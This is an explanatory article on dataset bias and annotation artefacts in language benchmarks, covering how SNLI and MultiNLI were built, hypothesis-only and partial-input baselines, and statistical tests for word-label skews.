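# Dataset bias and annotation artefacts in language benchmarks

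## What is dataset bias in a language benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with agreed answers, which researchers use to measure and compare language models. Its name usually refers to an ability, such as reasoning or reading comprehension, but a score only measures how many of its questions a model got right. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the examples in the collection and the task or population they are meant to represent. It can let a model score well without having the named ability, or make the score valid for only some people's language.

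*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and split each one into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Nobody can test a model on every possible word problem, so the problems in the benchmark have to represent the rest, and how well they do so depends on where they came from.

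### From source text to test score

The makers of a benchmark often start from existing text, such as photo captions, news articles or exam papers. Annotators, the people who write or label examples, turn that text into questions and answers. Many annotators are crowdworkers hired through an online platform. Other annotators may then check each answer, and the makers keep the answer that most annotators chose. Language models now do part of this work. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 43.3% of benchmarks contained items that their makers wrote by hand, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% contained items generated by a language model. The shares overlap because most benchmarks draw on more than one source.

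Finally, the makers divide the collection, most simply at random, into a training part, from which a model learns, and a test part, which they hold back for scoring. A random split exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, because it will fail on new ones. It doesn't expose a model that relies on a pattern running through the whole collection, because the pattern appears in both parts in about the same proportion. If annotators tended to put "not" into the false statements, they did so in both parts, and a model that has learned "not means false" will gain points on the test.

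In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) drew three sets of photos at random from one large collection and trained a neural network to tell which set each photo belonged to. When the sets were small enough, the network memorised every training photo. On new photos it was right about 33% of the time, no better than guessing, because there were no consistent differences between the sets for it to learn.

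A score on a random split measures how well a model handles data like its training data. Researchers call this an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source or data made by a different process. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the benchmark but fails on the task in general, and it can easily go unnoticed until someone runs an out-of-distribution test.

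### One premise, three hypotheses

Researchers learned much of what they know about these patterns from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise (such as "Two dogs are running through a field") and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors |
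| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at once |

NLI was for some years a standard measure of language understanding. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that papers announcing large language models had since almost entirely stopped using it, and that GPT-3's paper was the one exception. The two datasets below are therefore partly of historical interest, but the way their makers collected them is still instructive.

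Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, because existing hand-labelled collections were too small to train neural networks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions for it: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each original caption (the premise) therefore had one new caption (the hypothesis) for each label, which kept the labels balanced. The dog examples in the table come from the workers' instructions. About 2,500 workers contributed, and the finished corpus has 570,152 pairs.

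Bowman and colleagues used captions to reduce ambiguity about whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Having both sentences describe one photo mostly removes that ambiguity.

For about a tenth of the pairs, including all those in the test part, four more workers chose a label. The official label was the one that at least three of the five people, including the writer, agreed on. About 98% of the checked pairs got such a majority, and 58% were unanimous. After finding some random guessing in an early batch, Bowman and colleagues restricted the checking to about 30 workers they trusted. They also kept each caption in only one part of the corpus, so the parts share no premises, but the hypotheses in every part still come from the same pool of writers following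 the same instructions.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same method with different text. Their corpus, MultiNLI, takes its premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. 387 workers on the Hybrid platform wrote the hypotheses, again one per label, using instructions and examples adapted to the genre. The corpus contains about 433,000 pairs. Its training set covers only five genres, so MultiNLI has a "matched" test on those five and a "mismatched" test on the other five.

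A model's score on different data means little unless one knows how the data differ. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained on MultiNLI scored 72.3% on the matched test and 72.1% on the mismatched one, which draws on new genres. The same model scored only 60.7% on SNLI, compared with 86.7% for a copy trained on SNLI. The mismatched test had new source text, but its writers received nearly the same instructions, so it is a weak check on whether the model relies on the writers' habits. The drop on SNLI doesn't isolate those habits either, because SNLI uses image captions, which are an unusual kind of text.

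These percentages are accuracies, the share of examples that a model labels correctly. The relevant comparison is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) report baselines of 34.3% for SNLI and 35.4% for matched MultiNLI, which a classifier without access to the premise easily beat. When a model gives each example a score instead of a label, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

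Williams and colleagues themselves reported one of the patterns behind such results. Among the MultiNLI development examples that contain a negation, 48% are contradictions, compared with about a third in the corpus as a whole. This is an annotation artefact, meaning a pattern that comes from how people wrote or labelled the examples and predicts the answer without the intended reasoning. Checking the labels will not remove it because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, each example can be correct, and the problem is how the examples are distributed.

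### Two meanings of "bias"

An artefact is one kind of bias, a pattern that makes the test easier than the task. People also call a dataset biased when it represents some people's language or judgement more than others', for instance when it repeats stereotypes about women or when all the labellers come from one country. Liu and He make a similar distinction using the example of a collection of pictures of indoor furniture, which would be mostly free of social bias but still a poor sample of the visual world. People confuse the two senses often enough that *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) uses "fingerprints" where an earlier version used "bias".

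The same collection step can produce both kinds of bias, as it did in SNLI. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) looked for words that appear unusually often in hypotheses when the premise contains a given word. They measured this with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)), which is zero when two words occur together as often as expected by chance. In neutral hypotheses, the words associated with "women" in the premise included "gossip" and "husbands", while those associated with "men" included "supervisors" and "engineers".

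The gender stereotypes looked strongest under the neutral label, and Rudinger and colleagues suspect that this is because workers were asked to write something that *might* be true. A worker who knows only that there are some women in a photo has to make something up, and a stereotype comes easily to mind. The need to add something plausible also produces artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues found that writers of neutral hypotheses often added a cause or a purpose, so the word "because" became a clue to the label.

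A correctly labelled item can still contain a stereotype. One worker, asked to write a false caption for a photo of an African American man looking at butchered meat, wrote that a black man was in jail. The item is valid because the caption contradicts the photo.

Dataset bias can arise without crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, nearly the same instructions as SNLI's crowdworkers and found both giveaway words and gender stereotypes in the models' output. The instructions may not be the only cause, since language models learn to write from human text.

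### Name that dataset

The study of dataset bias is older in computer vision. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros introduced a game called "Name That Dataset". They took twelve popular image collections, most of which were meant to be as varied as possible, and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection a picture came from. If each collection had been a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier could have done little better than the 8% expected from guessing. It was right 39% of the time, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

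Some of this is expected, because one collection focused on city streets and another on single objects. So Torralba and Efros cropped out only the cars from five of the collections. The classifier still identified the source of 61% of them, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

To measure the effect of this, they trained car classifiers, each on one collection, and tested them on that collection and five others. They scored them by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures with cars above those without. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. The loss varied, from 7% of the score for the classifier trained on PASCAL VOC to 73% for the one trained on Caltech-101. When the object was a person, a classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on average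 on the other collections than on ImageNet, because two of them were easy. The change in score between datasets therefore reflects both the bias of the training data and the difficulty of the test data.

Torralba and Efros also pointed out that measuring a dataset's bias properly would mean comparing it with the real visual world, but any record of that world is another dataset with its own biases. Researchers can only compare datasets with each other, which won't reveal a bias the datasets share. Torralba and Efros suspected that photographers' habits, which may be much the same everywhere, create such a bias.

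Thirteen years later, Liu and He repeated the test with three much larger and more varied image collections from the web. Their network correctly identified which collection a new picture came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

Researchers disagree about which cues the network uses. Liu and He blurred the pictures and added noise, and because accuracy fell only moderately, they concluded that the network uses more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the result to image size, because shrinking or enlarging a picture leaves faint marks that depend on its original resolution. They gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in the DataComp collection,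 and each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When they grouped real photos by content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

The textures are strong evidence that resolution matters. But the 47% probably understates the differences in content, because a grouping algorithm sorts by whatever varies most, such as dogs versus beaches, which may not be what distinguishes the collections. A simple classifier trained with the dataset labels on the same content features reached 67%.

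Much the same is true of text. Mansour and Heckel used a classifier to identify which of three large text collections a passage came from. All three had been filtered from the same web archive by similar steps, yet the classifier was right 74.8% of the time, again compared with 33.3% by chance. For one pair of collections, removing line breaks and list markers lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 72.4%, so the classifier had relied partly on formatting and otherwise on the words.

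A benchmark becomes too easy when a pattern in its text correlates with the labels, as negation does in MultiNLI. But recognising which dataset a text comes from is not enough to guess the dataset's answers. Mansour and Heckel's collections, for example, are training text and have no answers to guess.

### Four ways in

Bias gets into a language benchmark through the instructions, the individual writers, the backgrounds of the labellers, and the choices its creators make when they assemble it.

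Writers imitate the examples in their instructions. The SNLI instructions include an example that rewords dogs as "animals" and a field as "outdoors", and Gururangan and colleagues found "animal" and "outdoors" among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished corpus.

Writers also have habits, and a small group can produce a great deal of text. The 387 people who wrote MultiNLI's hypotheses averaged about 1,100 each. Bowman and colleagues had to warn SNLI workers against reusing one sentence for many captions. If the same people wrote both the training and test examples, a model can score higher by learning their style.

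A majority label depends on who voted. About 42% of the checked SNLI pairs had at least one dissenter, and five different annotators might have chosen another label. Williams and colleagues had no demographic information about their workers, so they could not check whose reading of English the MultiNLI labels reflect.

The remaining biases come from how a benchmark is assembled, including where its wrong answers come from. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 40% of benchmarks were at least partly multiple-choice, which means they need distractors, or wrong answers. If distractors look different from right answers, a model can use that difference to pick the right one. Torralba and Efros had the same worry about pictures. If every boat in a collection is on water, a classifier must be trained on many pictures of water without boats before it will rely on the boat itself. Benchmarks that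 reuse existing material also inherit the choices made for its original purpose. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its examiners pick numbers that are easy to work with, and a benchmark built on its problems provides little evidence of how a model handles larger numbers.

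## How can a test be passed with half of the question hidden?

Annotation artefacts are rarely visible in individual examples, so researchers look for them with a partial-input baseline, a classifier given only part of each example. They can hide the premise in NLI, the passage in a reading test, or the question in a multiple-choice test. An NLI label describes how two sentences relate, so a classifier given only one of them shouldn't beat the majority-class baseline. If it does, something in that sentence predicts the label.

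Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the method as four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Remove the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

Step 3 gives the classifier a chance to learn the dataset's habits. A model that skips it can use only what it already knows.

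### Hypotheses without premises

Gururangan and colleagues hid the premises of SNLI and MultiNLI from fastText, a simple off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, against a majority-class baseline of 34.3%, and 53.9% of those in MultiNLI's matched test, against 35.4%. It still scored 52.3% on the mismatched test, which uses genres absent from the training data, as one would expect if the clues came from how people wrote the hypotheses and not from the source text.

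To find the clues, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label, as Rudinger and colleagues had done for pairs of words. PMI is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the label's share of the hypotheses containing the word, divided by its share of all hypotheses. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of those with a certain word are, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1.

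This measure is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs only five times, always in contradictions, gets the maximum score, possibly by chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The rare word's counts across the three labels become 105, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls almost to zero. The change would hardly affect a word that occurs 3,000 times, always in contradictions.

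| Label | Typical words | What the writer probably did |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, least | Replaced something specific with something vaguer |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Added a detail, cause or purpose that the premise leaves open |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Negated the premise or described something incompatible with it |

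"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and cats probably appear in contradictions because so many of the photos showed dogs. Each word helps with only a small share of examples, so the classifier has to combine many such clues. "Because", for instance, is among the strongest clues to the neutral label in MultiNLI, but it occurs in only 4.1% of neutral hypotheses.

The length of the hypothesis is another clue to its label. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Writers may have produced many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels. A hypothesis-only classifier can use the difference in length but not the overlap, because detecting overlap requires both sentences.

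### Easy and Hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues then used their classifier to divide the test sets. They called an example Easy if fastText had labelled it correctly without the premise, and Hard if it hadn't. They trained three of the best NLI models of the time on full examples and scored them on each part. The strongest, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. About 67% of the test is Easy, so its overall score should be

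0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 = 62.6 + 24.0 = 86.6

which matches the reported 86.5% apart from rounding. On matched MultiNLI the gap was wider, at 87.6% against 64.1%.

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts, noting that most of their correct answers were on Easy examples. For DIIN on SNLI the figure was about 72%, but Easy examples made up almost as large a share of the test. The 20.7-point gap between DIIN's accuracy on Easy and Hard examples is better evidence, though reliance on artefacts is not the only possible cause. Both fastText and DIIN tend to get ambiguous or mislabelled examples wrong, so these examples tend to end up in the Hard part and lower DIIN's accuracy there.

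The Hard score isn't an exact measure of ability either. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves that word mostly in neutral and entailed examples, so a model that treats "no" as a sign of contradiction will do worse on the Hard part than it would on data where the word was unrelated to the label. But fastText scores zero on the Hard part by construction, so DIIN's 72.7% must come from something fastText didn't use, most likely the premise.

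The gap has since become much smaller. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used a similar classifier to divide MultiNLI's matched development set into easy and hard examples. The classifier scored 54.3%, so the clues are still in the dataset. OLMo 3 32B, an open language model that they prompted without further training, was right on 93.6% of the easy examples and 87.4% of the hard ones.

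Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, discovered the same weakness independently. This experiment used Naive Bayes, a classifier that picks the label y with the highest value of

P(y) × P(x₁|y) × P(x₂|y) × … × P(xₙ|y)

where the x's are the words of the hypothesis. It reached 63.3% on SNLI. Tsuchiya also took two neural networks that had trained on complete examples and replaced every premise word with an "unknown word" symbol. On the examples that Naive Bayes had got right, the networks still scored 66.0% and 56.7%. On the rest they scored 33.7% and 34.7%, about what guessing would give. So both had learned to label a hypothesis by itself, though this doesn't prove that they did so when a premise was available.

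### Ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the method on ten datasets, using a neural network that read only the hypothesis. They sorted the datasets into three types by how each was made. In elicited datasets, people wrote a hypothesis to fit a label. In judged datasets, the hypotheses came from rules, software or existing text, and people only labelled them. Recast datasets were converted automatically from data for other language tasks.

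| Dataset | Type | Approximate pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | Elicited | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
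| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

SNLI shows by far the largest gain, which suggests that the gain comes mainly from asking people to write sentences to fit a given label. Tsuchiya suspected the same after Naive Bayes gained nothing on SICK, whose sentences also derive from photo captions but through hand-made rules. However, the four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, and a classifier with a few thousand training examples may fail to learn a pattern that it would have found in half a million. Training the classifier on only 10,000 pairs from SNLI would help to separate the two explanations.

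The recast datasets show that a classifier can succeed without relying on crowdworkers' writing habits. On SPR, which asks about properties such as whether someone was aware of an event, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result for models given the full input, which was 80.6%. It could correctly accept that "Mr. Falls" was sentient and reject the same claim about "the campaign" because of what the words mean. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias because it reflects a regularity in the world.

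FN+ has a cruder problem. Software generated the dataset's hypotheses by replacing words with possible paraphrases, and bad replacements often produced bad grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that their model had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. In the entailed group 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% in the other. The model could apparently get some of its answers by detecting ungrammatical sentences.

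The problem can be worse when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak collected hypotheses from three language models and ran the test on them. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written SNLI. A Naive Bayes classifier limited to ten words was right more than 60% of the time for each of the three models, but on SNLI it was barely more accurate than always choosing the most common label.

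### Questions without passages

Either the passage or the question can be hidden in a reading-comprehension test. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) created a passage-only test by pairing passages with random questions, and a question-only test by replacing the passage with gibberish that still contained the candidate answers. They used several neural networks, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

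| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1, overlap with the right answer) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills a gap in the 21st from ten candidates. When the missing word was a verb or a preposition, the model did better without the story. The words around such a gap are evidently a good guide to what belongs in it. Similar weaknesses appeared in bAbI, a set of 20 artificial reading tasks that a program generates from templates. On one task, a model given only the question scored 91%, against 93% with the passage as well. On four others, a model given only the passage scored above 80%.

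CNN and SQuAD were harder to pass with part of the input hidden. CNN replaces people's names with codes, which may have stopped models from using what they had learned about particular people. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed". They also worried that researchers have little reason to run such tests, because a new dataset may be easier to publish without an unflattering baseline.

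### When the baseline fails

Kaushik and Lipton praise SQuAD because models score low on it when given only part of the input. Feng and colleagues argue that a low score shows only that one model found no usable pattern in that part. There may still be a trivial pattern that appears when the parts are combined.

"Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines" uses artificial datasets to show that a dataset can be solvable without inference even when partial-input models fail on it. One of these datasets contains three copies of every SNLI example, each with a different label and with its premise replaced by the name of that label. Because each hypothesis occurs once with every label, no hypothesis-only model can beat 33.3% accuracy, but a model that sees the premise can score 100% by reading the label there.

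A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so they devised another that evades both baselines. They put one code word (A, C or E) in the premise and another (B, D or F) in the hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
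| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once. If a dataset contained only these nine combinations, one code word alone would be no help in predicting the label, but the two together would always give it.

Feng and colleagues looked for something similar in real data by giving a BERT classifier SNLI's hypotheses plus the last noun of each premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one example, the premise has a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis has him crying. The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment", but adding the word "camera" changed the answer to "contradiction", because in similar training captions children were smiling at cameras. Whether this is an artefact is debatable, since people do tend to smile at cameras and a human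 guesser might use the same clue, so the artificial datasets are the stronger evidence.

Hypothesis-only models gained nothing on SICK in either Tsuchiya's experiment or Poliak's. Yet, as Gururangan and colleagues mention, Lai and Hockenmaier had reported in 2014 that negation and the overlap between the two sentences were highly predictive of SICK's labels.

A partial-input baseline can also fail because the model is too weak. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, tried newer models on three reading-comprehension datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD with some unanswerable questions. Partial-input models beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points. The set-up differs from Kaushik and Lipton's, but the result makes it risky to attribute the earlier failure on SQuAD to the dataset.

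Testing a model without first training it on the benchmark can also hide bias. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) tested a language model on questions about images without showing it the images. Before any training on the benchmarks, the model scored 24.2% on the multiple-choice questions in MMStar and 25.5% on those in VSI-Bench, about what guessing would give. After training on the text of some test questions, its score on others rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, a difference between the benchmarks that was mostly hidden before this training.

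Makers of new benchmarks still draw the conclusion that Feng and colleagues warned against. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI benchmark about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two chat models given only hypotheses had F1 scores between 21% and 29%. Because these scores are below 33.3%, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. But the models were apparently not trained on SEA-NLI, so they could not have learned its clues. The comparison with 33.3% is also doubtful. If the three labels are equally common and F1 is averaged over them, a model that always answers "neutral", which is a reasonable answer when there is no premise, gets 33.3% accuracy but an F1 of 16.7%.

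*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) trained its hypothesis-only classifiers on a related dataset. They scored far below full-input models, and the paper concluded from this drop that the new benchmark has no hypothesis-only artefacts. But a large drop doesn't rule out artefacts. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues' BERT classifier dropped from 88.3% to 70.1% without the premise, which was still twice the majority baseline.

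### When the baseline succeeds

A successful baseline proves that a clue exists, but not that a model with the full input uses it, because the baseline is a different model that had nothing else to learn from. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person learning a task from examples. If the relevant half is hidden, the person has to learn the clues, but with both halves available they may well learn the task.

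Researchers tested whether models were ignoring the premise by editing it. From SNLI they chose examples that a simple model had labelled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or by counting words and short phrases. They left the hypothesis unchanged and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that had answered correctly from the hypothesis alone would give the same answer again and be wrong. In one example, the hypothesis says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking the ox in a green field, and in the new one she is riding it through the Sahara.

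RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, averaged about 73% on 300 such examples after training on ordinary SNLI. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment. That doesn't fit the paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70%. On another 300 examples, from a related task with two labels, it scored about 75%. So the model used the premise most of the time, though less reliably than its 91% on the standard test would suggest. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs".

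Elazar and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion with a test that needs no hand editing. They replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, so that "The dog barked" might precede a hypothesis about some men. The right answer is then almost always "neutral". They counted how often a model's answer changed in the cases where it had not originally answered "neutral".

The result depended on the dataset. Models fine-tuned on RTE, a small NLI dataset on which hypothesis-only models gained little, changed their answers at least 97% of the time, compared with only 47% to 82% for models fine-tuned on MultiNLI. On reading comprehension, models were attentive in more than 95% of cases even though the partial-input baselines were very strong. Models were therefore usually attentive when the baseline was weak, but could be either attentive or inattentive when it was strong.

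Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because two random photo captions often still contradict each other, so their results don't directly conflict with Srikanth and Rudinger's. A model could pass Elazar and colleagues' test just by checking whether the two sentences share words, since random pairs share few.

Ordinary scores can hide large differences in how models respond to the premise. In one of their comparisons, they trained the model T5-large on MultiNLI, with and without extra examples that had random premises and the label "neutral". Both versions scored 89.3% on the standard development set, but when given a random premise, one changed its answer 71.5% of the time and the other 99.7%.

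More recent models can do well without the usual clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on 148 new NLI examples, written by two other language models that were told to avoid the best-known clues. All eight scored between 93% and 98%. The examples were fairly easy, but clues in the hypothesis alone can't explain such scores.

Current models can still learn to depend on a clue when trained on a flawed dataset. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied benchmarks in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's work and identifies the step where it went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's makers had inserted an error into each run. The agent's written reasoning stopped at the error in all but one log, so choosing the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, without special training, found the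 error in 58.8% of the logs, while models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5, also without special training, lost 9.

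## When is a pattern a flaw in the data and when is it part of the language?

Adding "not" to a sentence is one of the simplest ways to contradict it. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) sorted contradictions into types, including those that come from negation and those that come from words with opposite meanings. People who write contradictions will therefore probably use "not" more often than people who write entailments, even if they take no shortcuts. So the link between negation and contradiction in MultiNLI could come partly from English and partly from the crowdworkers' habits.

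Researchers often use the term "spurious correlation" for a pattern that a model shouldn't rely on. In statistics, the term means a correlation without causation. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The most common objection to a pattern, in 44% of the papers, was that it fails on new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it is harmful (28%) and that a person wouldn't use it (18%). Negation in NLI is relevant to the task and people use it, so whether it counts as spurious depends on which objection one applies.

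### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a very strict rule. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should reveal anything about the label. A feature is usually the presence of a particular word. They call a task a competency problem if, for every feature xᵢ and label y,

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

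Under this rule, all correlations between single words and labels are spurious. In a dataset that met it, every word would occur equally often with each label. In NLI, which has three labels, a third of the hypotheses containing "not" would be contradictions, a third neutral and a third entailed.

Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It appears mostly in favourable reviews, a pattern that annotators did not cause. But competent speakers know that "amazing" can also occur in negated or sarcastic sentences, and they work out what the whole sentence means. Gardner and colleagues accept that a program for sorting reviews should use the word. They object to the pattern in a test of understanding, because a model can score points there by relying on how often reviewers use "amazing" favourably.

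They also modelled how annotators might create such correlations. In their model, someone collects examples from a perfectly balanced source with two labels, 1 and 0. A share f of the examples contain a certain word. When an example has both that word and label 0, the collector discards it with probability r and draws again. The collector keeps all other examples.

Let A be the probability that the example finally kept contains the word and has label 1. This can happen on the first draw, with probability f/2. Or the collector discards the first draw, with probability fr/2, and the process starts again:

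A = f/2 + (fr/2) × A, so A = f / (2 − fr)

Let B be the probability that the kept example contains the word, with either label:

B = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2) × B, so B = f(2 − r) / (2 − fr)

Dividing A by B gives the share of the word's occurrences that have label 1:

p(1 | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the collector discards nothing, the share is 50%. It rises to 67% when r is 0.5 and to 100% when r is 1. The word's frequency f cancels out, so the same habit skews rare and common words equally.

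In a dataset with n occurrences of the word, the observed share has mean 1/(2 − r) and variance (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n). (The paper squares this whole fraction except for n, apparently by mistake, but its test doesn't use the result.) A larger n reduces the variance but doesn't change the mean, so collecting more examples from the same people in the same way doesn't remove the skew. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that annotators' biases often have a similar effect, not that annotators think like this.

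### "Nobody" and "sleeping"

To detect a skew, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share p̂ with the share p₀ expected by chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the number of standard errors between the observed share and chance. They tested about 28,000 words from SNLI, and with so many words some will look unusual by luck, so they divided their 1% significance level by the number of words. A word then counts as an artefact only if its z reaches about 5.

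For example, Proebsting and Poliak counted words in the SNLI training hypotheses for a third of the premises, 133,629 pairs in all. They included every use of a word, whatever the pair's label, and counted "Nobody" and "nobody" separately. Since SNLI has three almost equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3.

| Word | Label it points to | Occurrences | Share with that label | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
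| Nobody | Contradiction | 592 | 93% | 0.0194 | 31 |
| sleeping | Contradiction | 1,747 | 84% | 0.0113 | 45 |
| balances | Entailment | 11 | 82% | 0.142 | 3.4 |

For "Nobody", the calculation is (0.93 − 0.333) / 0.0194 = 30.8. With three labels, the sampling model gives contradictions a share of 1/(3 − 2r), where r is the fraction of non-contradictions that writers discard. A share of 0.93 gives r ≈ 0.96, as if the writers had discarded 96% of the "Nobody" sentences that weren't contradictions.

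Without smoothing, pointwise mutual information would rank "Nobody" above "sleeping" because "Nobody" is more concentrated in one label. The z-statistic reverses the order because "sleeping" is about three times as common, and z measures how strong the evidence for a skew is rather than how large the skew is. In a smaller part of SNLI, Poliak and colleagues found "sleeping" 108 times, with 88% of its uses in contradictions. That gives a z of only 12, even though the skew is slightly larger there.

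A larger dataset also gives more evidence of its writers' habits, so the test can detect more artefacts even when the habits are the same. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer artefacts in a random 24% of SNLI than in all of it. They took this as support for their prediction that larger datasets have more artefacts, but the writers' habits were the same in both. The formula also assumes that every occurrence is independent, so a worker who reused one "Nobody" sentence for many captions would inflate z.

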